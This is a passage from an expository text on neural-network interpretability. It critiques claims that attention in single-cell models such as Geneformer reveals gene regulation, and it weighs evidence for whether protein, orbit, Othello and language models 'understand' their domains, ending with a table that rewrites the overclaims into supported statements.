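| Variance of the other gene | No | 0.881 |
| Mean expression of the other gene | No | 0.84 |
| Share of cells in which the other gene went undetected | No | 0.81 |

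(The last three scores come from a smaller set of 151 experiments, in which correlation scored 0.696.)

Variance does best although it contains no information about regulation between the two genes. Genes with high variance are easier to detect as changed, whatever the cause. An invented example shows how a fixed ranking can therefore score well. Four genes, ranked by variance, are A, B, C and D. The first experiment changes A and B, which both rank above the unchanged genes, so the AUROC is 1. The second changes A and C. C ranks below the unchanged gene B, but the other three comparisons between a changed and an unchanged gene are right, so the AUROC is 0.75. The average is 0.875, even though the ranking ignores which gene the experimenter turned down.

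### Whether attention adds anything

A score can predict less well than variance and still add information to it, so Kendiukhov trained logistic regressions on 559,720 pairs of genes and tested them on experiments left out of training. With only the three single-gene properties, the AUROC was 0.895. Adding attention lowered it by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The results were essentially the same with more flexible models, other performance measures and unseen target genes.

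Another control matched each gene that changed with unchanged genes that had a similar mean, variance and detection rate. Attention's AUROC dropped to 0.609 and correlation's to 0.574. Attention still tended to rank the changed genes slightly higher, but adding it to the single-gene properties again did not improve prediction. Imperfect matching probably explains much of the remaining signal.

A null result is informative only if the test could have found an effect. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (2026), adds a simulation with 20 transcription factors and known targets. Adding a score for each gene pair to the single-gene properties raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. A gain that large is possible only when the single-gene properties alone score near chance, as they did here because all simulated genes had the same variance. On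 the real data they score 0.895, so the gain can be at most 0.105. The simulation tests the statistics, but not whether attention in a trained transformer would reveal regulation that the network had learned.

The result may also depend on the cells tested. Chen and colleagues excluded malignant cells and immortalised cell lines from Geneformer's training data because mutations may change what genes do in them. K562 is such a line, so attention might do better in ordinary cells. Kendiukhov did test ordinary human T cells, but with only seven usable experiments.

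Second, regulation differs from response. A transcription factor may control a gene whose level other mechanisms hold steady, so turning the factor down changes that level little. A gene may also vary a lot because many factors control it, and correcting for variance then removes some real regulatory signal. The regressions show only that attention is redundant for predicting these responses, so it could still contain information about regulation.

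### Removing the "regulatory" heads

Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and their known targets. Kendiukhov then removed the top-ranked heads by zero ablation and recalculated the AUROC for the K562 experiments. Removing the top 50 left the AUROC at 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. The paper concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones.

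| Removed part | Drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Top 20 "regulatory" heads | 0.0003 |
| Top 50 "regulatory" heads | 0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| MLP block in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |
| MLP block in layer 8 | 0.0053 |

The random heads are a poor basis for this conclusion. Removing 50 of them did less damage than removing 10 or 20, so the result seems to depend on which heads were drawn.

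The zeros point to a more serious problem. Attention at layer 13 depends only on the output of earlier layers. If the AUROC comes from attention at layer 13, removing heads in layer 14 or MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15 cannot change it, because even the layer 13 MLP block runs after that layer's attention. These interventions left the score exactly unchanged. Removing the MLP block in layer 8, which runs earlier, did lower the score.

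Neither version of the paper states which layer the ablation scores come from, so the matter is not settled, but the indirect evidence for layer 13 is strong. The score before any heads were removed is 0.704, the same as for layer 13, whereas layer 15 scored 0.743. The supplement lists the ablation scores as derived from attention, and the journal version calls layer 13 the primary layer for evaluation. The paper attributes the result to redundancy, with other parts of the network making up for the loss. But redundancy would normally leave small differences, and the effects of removing a whole layer's heads are unlikely to cancel out to four decimal places.

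Reading the score at layer 13 would also explain why random heads seemed more important. The match with TRRUST generally improves with depth, so many of the top-ranked heads are probably in late layers, where removing them could not affect the score. Of 20 heads drawn at random from all 18 layers, about 14 would come from before layer 13.

Kendiukhov checked that the interventions changed the network's internal states and output. The ablations therefore had some effect, but a change after layer 13 could not affect a score taken from layer 13. The check also suggests that the top-ranked heads matter. When Kendiukhov forced ten of them to spread their attention evenly, the model's output moved about 23 times as far as when he did the same to ten random heads. Late heads are closer to the output, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that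 these heads are dispensable.

Taking the score from the last layer would fix the order of events, but the score would still measure attention rather than Geneformer's predictions. A more direct experiment would hide known target genes, leave their transcription factor visible, and measure how much the log probability of each target falls when the "regulatory" heads are removed. Repeating the test with equally variable genes that the factor does not control would provide a comparison.

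The journal version adds a test on scGPT, which has 96 heads, using cells from three tissues. The score here is the match between attention and TRRUST, which was 0.78 to 0.80 with all heads in place. Removing the top 20 heads lowered it by 0.039 in immune tissue, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Random sets of 20 lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, with wide variation between sets. The top-ranked heads therefore do not stand out, but removing them clearly has an effect, although the paper describes the result as null. (The text presents this as a test on the running model, but a summary table marks that test as not run for scGPT.)

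### What the attention patterns do contain

Geneformer's attention reflects some known biology. It matches known protein interactions with an AUROC of 0.640 in the first layer and 0.485 in the last. The match with TRRUST rises from 0.558 in the first layer to 0.750 in layer 15, compared with 0.649 for plain correlation. When Kendiukhov controlled for how strongly each pair of genes correlates, 97 percent of the association with TRRUST remained. This counts against the preprint's title, which reduces attention to co-expression. The journal version's title no longer mentions co-expression.

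Single-gene properties explain much more. When Kendiukhov removed what the genes' mean, variance and detection rate could predict, the match at layer 13 fell from 0.66 to 0.54, losing about three quarters of the signal above chance. Attention weights thus seem to be higher for certain genes as well as for certain pairs, and many of those genes appear in TRRUST.

Even an AUROC of 0.75 does not give a biologist a usable list. Known TRRUST pairs made up only 0.009 percent of the candidates, and none were among the 1,000 pairs with the most attention at any layer tested. Some of those 1,000 may be real pairs missing from the database, but a biologist cannot identify them from the score alone.

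In RPE1, a line of retinal cells, attention outperformed correlation across 1,167 experiments, with an AUROC of 0.747 against 0.658. This would not be expected if attention only repeated correlation. But variance alone reached 0.866, and the three single-gene properties together reached 0.942. Adding attention to those three properties raised the AUROC by only 0.0001. After matching for single-gene properties, attention's advantage over correlation nearly disappeared, at 0.568 against 0.561. In K562 experiments that turned genes up instead of down, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65.

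**Scoring within cell states.** A regulatory link that exists in only one type of cell can disappear in an average over many types. Kendiukhov therefore grouped similar cells, scored the gene pairs within each group and, in the main version of the method, kept the highest score for each pair. The paper reports that this improved recovery of known links in brain tissue by a factor of up to 1.85. The supplement gives the same ratio for simulated data, where F1 rose from 0.486 to 0.900. On real Geneformer attention from brain cells, the largest gain in AUROC was 0.060, at layer 8, and layer 13, which already had the best score, did not improve. The journal version describes the scores within each group as correlations, so the 1.85-fold improvement may be weak evidence about attention.

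### Replies and the wider dispute

The developers of scGPT and Geneformer do not seem to have replied to the study in print. Chen and colleagues, who include Geneformer's original developer, answer an older criticism that such models predict a hidden gene no better than a rule that always picks the most common gene at that rank. A Geneformer trained on a tenth of the data significantly outperformed this rule. They also report that the largest model, without training for the task, distinguished targets of the gene NOTCH1 from other genes better than simpler methods trained for it.

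These results concern what the whole network can do, so they are compatible with a null result for attention. Kendiukhov also stresses that a model can predict well even if gene regulation can't be read from its attention. *Residual-stream geometry* reports that the network's running state adds regulatory information, which would make it a better place to look for regulation than the attention weights.

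Other researchers doubt the models' abilities more generally. Microsoft researchers found that without task-specific training, both models were worse than conventional methods at grouping cells by type. In *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* (2026), an informal account of the study, Kendiukhov cites a comparison in which none of five such models outperformed deliberately simple baselines at predicting the effects of altered genes. Kendiukhov also notes that developers mostly test their models after further training on a task, while independent researchers often test them without it. This makes the two sets of results hard to compare.

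### Choosing a baseline for a claim about pairs

The variance example suggests a general rule for testing whether attention reveals a relation between two things. The baseline should use only what is known about each thing separately, not how they are paired. Correlation was too weak a baseline here because, like attention, it partly tracks which genes respond to everything.

In the press example, suppose an engineer claims that attention between warnings and faults shows which warning leads to which fault. Oil faults follow 40 percent of all warnings, and belt faults follow 5 percent. A head that always favours oil faults would score well for every type of warning, and so would a list of faults ordered by frequency. Now suppose belt faults follow 20 percent of overheating warnings. The overall frequencies don't capture this connection, so a head that had learned it should improve a prediction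 that already uses them. The engineer can test for that improvement on new logs before removing any heads.

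## Deciding whether "the model understands" is supported

People often move from a claim about a head's function to "the model understands faults" and skip the intermediate claim that the network represents the structure of its domain. The press model would represent that structure if, for example, it tracked the press's temperature and oil level and based its forecasts on them. Saying that the network understands presses, or intends to prevent breakdowns, adds mental terms to that intermediate claim.

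A head's attention pattern provides little evidence about whether a network represents its domain. A head that links warnings to faults could look the same in a network that tracks the temperature and in one that has stored typical sequences of entries. The two networks would differ on unusual logs, such as one with an overheating warning from a press that has been idle for a week. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from the network's behaviour on unusual inputs and from experiments that change its internal state.

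### Protein contacts from stored motifs

Vig and colleagues found that some heads link amino acids that touch in the folded protein, which raises the question of whether protein models have learned the physics of folding. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, compared three explanations for the contacts that ESM-2 predicts. The model might have learned the physics, stored statistics for each protein family about which positions tend to mutate together, or stored such statistics for pairs of short sequence motifs that occur in many families. On a familiar protein, all three could produce the same attention pattern.

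The physics explanation was already doubtful, because ESM-2 does better on proteins with many relatives in its training data. Zhang and colleagues tested the explanation on 18 protein variants, each missing a part because the cell spliced the gene's message differently. One variant of myoglobin lacks two helices. Their absence exposes water-repelling amino acids that normally face the inside of the protein, so the remainder probably can't keep its usual shape. ESMFold, which builds structures from ESM-2's output, predicted the usual shape anyway, with a typical deviation of only 0.81 ångströms. AlphaFold2, which is not a language model, made the same kind of error. Zhang and colleagues had no laboratory structures of the variants, so their objection to the predictions rests on chemistry.

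To separate the other two explanations, the researchers used an add-on that predicts contacts from ESM-2's attention weights. They hid all of a protein except two segments of 11 amino acids, chosen because the model predicts contacts between them from the full sequence, and then gradually revealed the rest. For segments close together in the chain, revealing about 16 amino acids next to each segment restored the contacts in half of the pairs. Revealing random positions was only about a third as effective. Some contacts returned abruptly, such as one in the protein SusD that was absent with 13 neighbouring amino acids revealed on each side and fully restored with 14.

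ESM-2 therefore doesn't need the whole protein to predict a contact, which supports the explanation that it stores pairs of motifs. A rough calculation shows that this storage is feasible. Storing statistics for every pair of positions in 20,000 protein families would take about 261 billion parameters, but keeping only about four contacts per position would take 4 billion, close to the roughly 3 billion at which ESM-2's improvement tapers off.

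However, the experiment does not rule out that the model is recalling folds it has stored. The revealed stretch might be enough for the model to match the whole protein to one of them, and in some cases the model also predicted contacts in parts that were still hidden.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can be almost perfectly accurate on its training task without representing the law that produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits from ten million solar systems. Its predictions of positions in new systems had an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they tested it on the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

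F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

They trained the model further to predict the size of this force in 10,000 solar systems. Then they used symbolic regression, which searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for five separate samples of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not include distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time when they applied it to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

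*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the form of the input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many earlier positions the models could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read two kinds of quantity from the models' activity.

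| Earlier positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Transformers can therefore represent forces, at least in this simple setting. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model applies one law consistently after further training, and that question remains open for the model with two positions.

The models with more context also predicted orbits more accurately. High accuracy was therefore associated with describing the orbit geometrically, as Kepler did, rather than with Newton's forces. Ellipses are also real structure, so the claim that "the model represents the structure of its domain" is incomplete unless it specifies which quantities the model represents.

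### Whether OthelloGPT has a model of the board

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers of eight heads that receives only a list of moves and learns to predict legal next moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) concluded that the model maintains a representation of the board. Probes could read the state of the squares from the network's activity. When the researchers edited this activity so that the probe showed a different board, the model predicted moves legal on the edited board.

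These probes were small neural networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such a probe might itself compute the board. Linear probes are much less able to do this, but Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that they had error rates above 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) solved this problem by coding discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of as black or white. Linear probes then exceeded 99 percent accuracy from the end of layer four onwards, and edits along the directions they had found changed the predicted moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven language models trained on Othello also learned the layout of the board.

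Other researchers studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves, and found many local rules. One early neuron roughly follows the rule "if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong and other components have to correct it.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically by fitting short decision trees to each neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then removed the neurons that respond to one pattern of discs. On squares outside the centre, the probability of the legal move fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of positions with that pattern, compared with only 0.76 percent of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons are thus fairly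 specific to their pattern, but the network evidently has other ways to find most legal moves.

These results are compatible with a representation of the board. The probes and edits show what information the network has and uses, while the rules describe how it obtains and applies that information. An ordinary Othello program also checks many lines of squares one by one. If the rules are only approximate, though, the model should make errors that an exact program would not. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves is low but grows during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58.

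**New tasks about the board.** Vafa and colleagues tested whether models trained on Othello use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a small set of labelled games and examined how it labelled other games. They measured two probabilities:

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ lead to the same board)

D-IB = P(m(x) ≠ m(x′) | x and x′ lead to different boards)

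Here x and x′ are two sequences of moves, and m(x) is the label the model gives x. Both measures are needed because a model that labelled every game 0 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. On the paper's scale, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict moves had not made the model more likely to use the board.

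The trained models tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves, apparently because it had retained the information required for its original task.

Part of the dispute is over the definition of "world model". *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. OthelloGPT meets this definition. Chawla and colleagues also trained models on pairs of Othello variants with different rules, and found that probes trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as effectively as that game's own probes. Vafa and colleagues also require the model to rely on the board when it generalises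 to a new task. Their transformer failed this test, but they did not test the network from the original probing studies.

The training data also matter. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) compared two versions of OthelloGPT, one trained on random legal games and the other on championship games. It replaced some of each model's moves with other legal ones, which took the games into less familiar positions. The version trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship version failed immediately. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain far fewer kinds of position. The claim that OthelloGPT has a model of the board is therefore well supported for the version trained on random games but poorly supported for the championship version.

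### When mental terms are justified

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who named parts of their programs after what they hoped the parts would do. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The press engineer can do the same with a "fault anticipation head". Renaming it "head 5.3" changes none of the ablation results, so if the case for anticipation then looks weaker, the original name had made it seem stronger than the results justified.

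Murray Shanahan applies a similar caution to language models in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Nobody is misled when people say that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed, but the same shorthand can mislead when applied to language models because their text is so convincing. If someone asks a model who first walked on the Moon, the model computes which words are likely to follow the question, and Shanahan argues that this alone does not amount to knowing the answer. He would still let people use words such as "knows" and "believes", but wants them to keep in mind how the system works. He also distinguishes the bare model from larger systems built around it, which may be able to check their statements against the world.

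The philosopher Daniel Dennett allows mental terms more readily. In what he calls the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. In his view, mental terms are justified if this predicts behaviour well and no simpler description works as well. Dennett recounts a programmer's remark that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although no part of the program contained such an instruction.

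On this view, mental terms can apply to a whole system without applying to any of its parts. Saying that "Leela prefers safe moves" helps predict which sacrifices the chess network will reject. But an engineer who has a precise label for a head learns nothing more from the claim that it "is trying to predict failure". Dennett makes the same point about a lectern. Saying that it wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know.

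The intentional stance also has to predict a model's behavior in unfamiliar cases. If the orbit model believed Newton's law, it should have predicted forces that obey it, but it did not. If the press model wanted to prevent breakdowns, it should respond to a new type of alarm once the log includes an explanation of the alarm. Dennett's standard is more permissive than McDermott's, but it requires the same tests on unusual inputs.

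Some philosophers now define understanding in a way that researchers can test inside a network. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) asks whether a system has an internal model of its target, and uses OthelloGPT's board as an example. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise contrasts keeping track of the board with exploiting superficial statistics. This approach lets experiments refute the claim that a model understands, but readers may take "understands" in its everyday sense and expect abilities that nobody has tested, such as explaining a move or adapting to a change in the rules.

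An error that looks like pattern matching doesn't rule out understanding either, at least if people are the standard. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios. In one, soup is on a table, someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many people got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. Human accuracy was 71 percent overall and, across question types, correlated at 0.89 with the performance of Gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were more accurate than people, at 90 and 87 percent, but their answers resembled human answers less.

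Critics who treat such errors as proof that a model does not understand would have to conclude the same about the participants. A better comparison would give people and models the same unusual cases and set the standard for understanding in advance.

### What "cognitive heads" adds

Two recent papers name attention heads after human mental functions. *Cognitive Mirrors* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports "cognitive heads" for eight functions in language models, including retrieval (finding information in the prompt), knowledge recall (producing facts learned in training), mathematical calculation and decision-making. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to models that also process images.

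Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o split questions into 3,402 subquestions, each labelled with one function, and human annotators checked the results. For each subquestion, they recorded the output of every head at the five most important tokens of the model's answer, and they trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs. They called the heads that most influenced the classifier the cognitive heads for that function.

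The classifier can use any feature that distinguishes the answers. Answers to calculation questions usually contain numbers, so a head that responds to digits could qualify as a "mathematical calculation" head, much as a cysteine head can look like a modification head. Jiang and colleagues checked that the phrasing and length of their subquestions overlapped across functions, but the content of the answers could still differ.

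Ma and colleagues then masked the selected heads by multiplying their output by a number close to zero, such as 0.001, and compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random heads. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed similar to the model's answers before masking.

| Model | Masked heads | Retrieval questions (%) | Recall questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | Random | 84.7 | 83.8 |
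| Llama3.1-8B | Retrieval | 8.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Recall | 75.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 75.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 38.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 71.2 | 30.3 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones, and in Qwen3-8B the effects also match the labels. But in Llama3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads changed more answers to recall questions than masking the recall heads did, though a second similarity measure, COMET, gives the opposite order. The specificity formula used earlier for the press head, with random masking as the baseline, gives 0.83 for Llama's recall heads and 0.60 for its retrieval heads, where 0.50 means no specificity. The label "retrieval head" is therefore too narrow for the latter group.

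The paper calls these percentages accuracy, but they measure whether an answer changed, not whether it was right, so a wrong answer that stayed the same counts as a success. The main result also has exceptions. In Llama3.2-3B, masking the calculation heads left 80.1 percent of answers to calculation questions unchanged, compared with 69.7 percent when random heads were masked.

In a separate test that measured correct answers, masking the calculation heads of Llama3.1-8B lowered its score on 100 school mathematics problems from 82 to 38 percent. This is a large effect, but the test did not mask random heads for comparison. Strengthening the calculation heads raised the score to 84 percent, a gain of two problems.

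Jiang and colleagues masked the "high-level visual reception" heads of six models and tested them on 200 questions about pictures. They report a significant drop in all six, but only one model's score collapsed, from 54 to 7 percent. The other five changed by three points or less, and two improved slightly. On mathematical questions about pictures, two models' scores collapsed when the "math reasoning" heads were masked, but another's rose from 20 to 29 percent.

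Jiang and colleagues also masked heads for simpler functions and measured the effect on later steps of a problem. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, they used only subquestions that the model had originally answered correctly. Masking any one of five groups of heads, including those for recognising colours and shapes, reduced the score on mathematical steps to between 17 and 50 percent. They interpret this as a hierarchy in which simple functions support complex ones. General damage to the model would produce the same result, and a control with random heads could help distinguish the two explanations.

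If we follow McDermott and rename the recall heads "group 2", all of these results remain, but the comparison with human thought disappears. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models organise reasoning in a manner akin to human cognition, and they liken groups of heads to regions of the brain. But they recorded no brain activity and did not compare the models' errors with people's. They chose the eight functions from psychology as labels before training the classifier, so finding heads for each function does not show that the network divides its work in the same way. Jiang and colleagues are more cautious, saying that they do not claim complete alignment with human cognition or equate their analysis of heads with the full scope of human reasoning.

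### Rewriting the claims

The table replaces five overclaims with statements that the evidence supports. The last column names an experiment that could justify a stronger statement.

| Overclaim | Supported claim | Missing test |
|---|---|---|
| "ESM-2 understands how proteins fold." | ESM-2 can predict many contacts from two short segments and their neighbouring amino acids, probably using stored statistics about pairs of motifs. | Compare its predictions with laboratory structures of spliced variants and of proteins with no relatives in its training data. |
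| "The orbit model has discovered the laws of motion." | The model predicts positions accurately in solar systems like those it was trained on, but its force predictions follow no single law. | Repeat the force test on models trained with continuous coordinates and only two earlier positions. |
| "OthelloGPT understands Othello." | The version trained on random legal games represents the board and uses it to predict legal moves. | Train that same network on new tasks about the board and check whether it still uses its board representation. |
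| "Leela's head L12H12 plans ahead." | When the opponent can capture the piece that has just moved, L12H12 often carries information about the player's following move, and this affects the choice of move. | Repeat the interventions under slightly different rules, so that stored combinations no longer work. |
| "Llama3.1-8B has heads for recalling knowledge." | Masking heads selected with recall questions changes the answers to such questions more than masking random heads does. | Score the answers for correctness, use control heads from the same layers, and compare recall questions with others whose answers look alike. |
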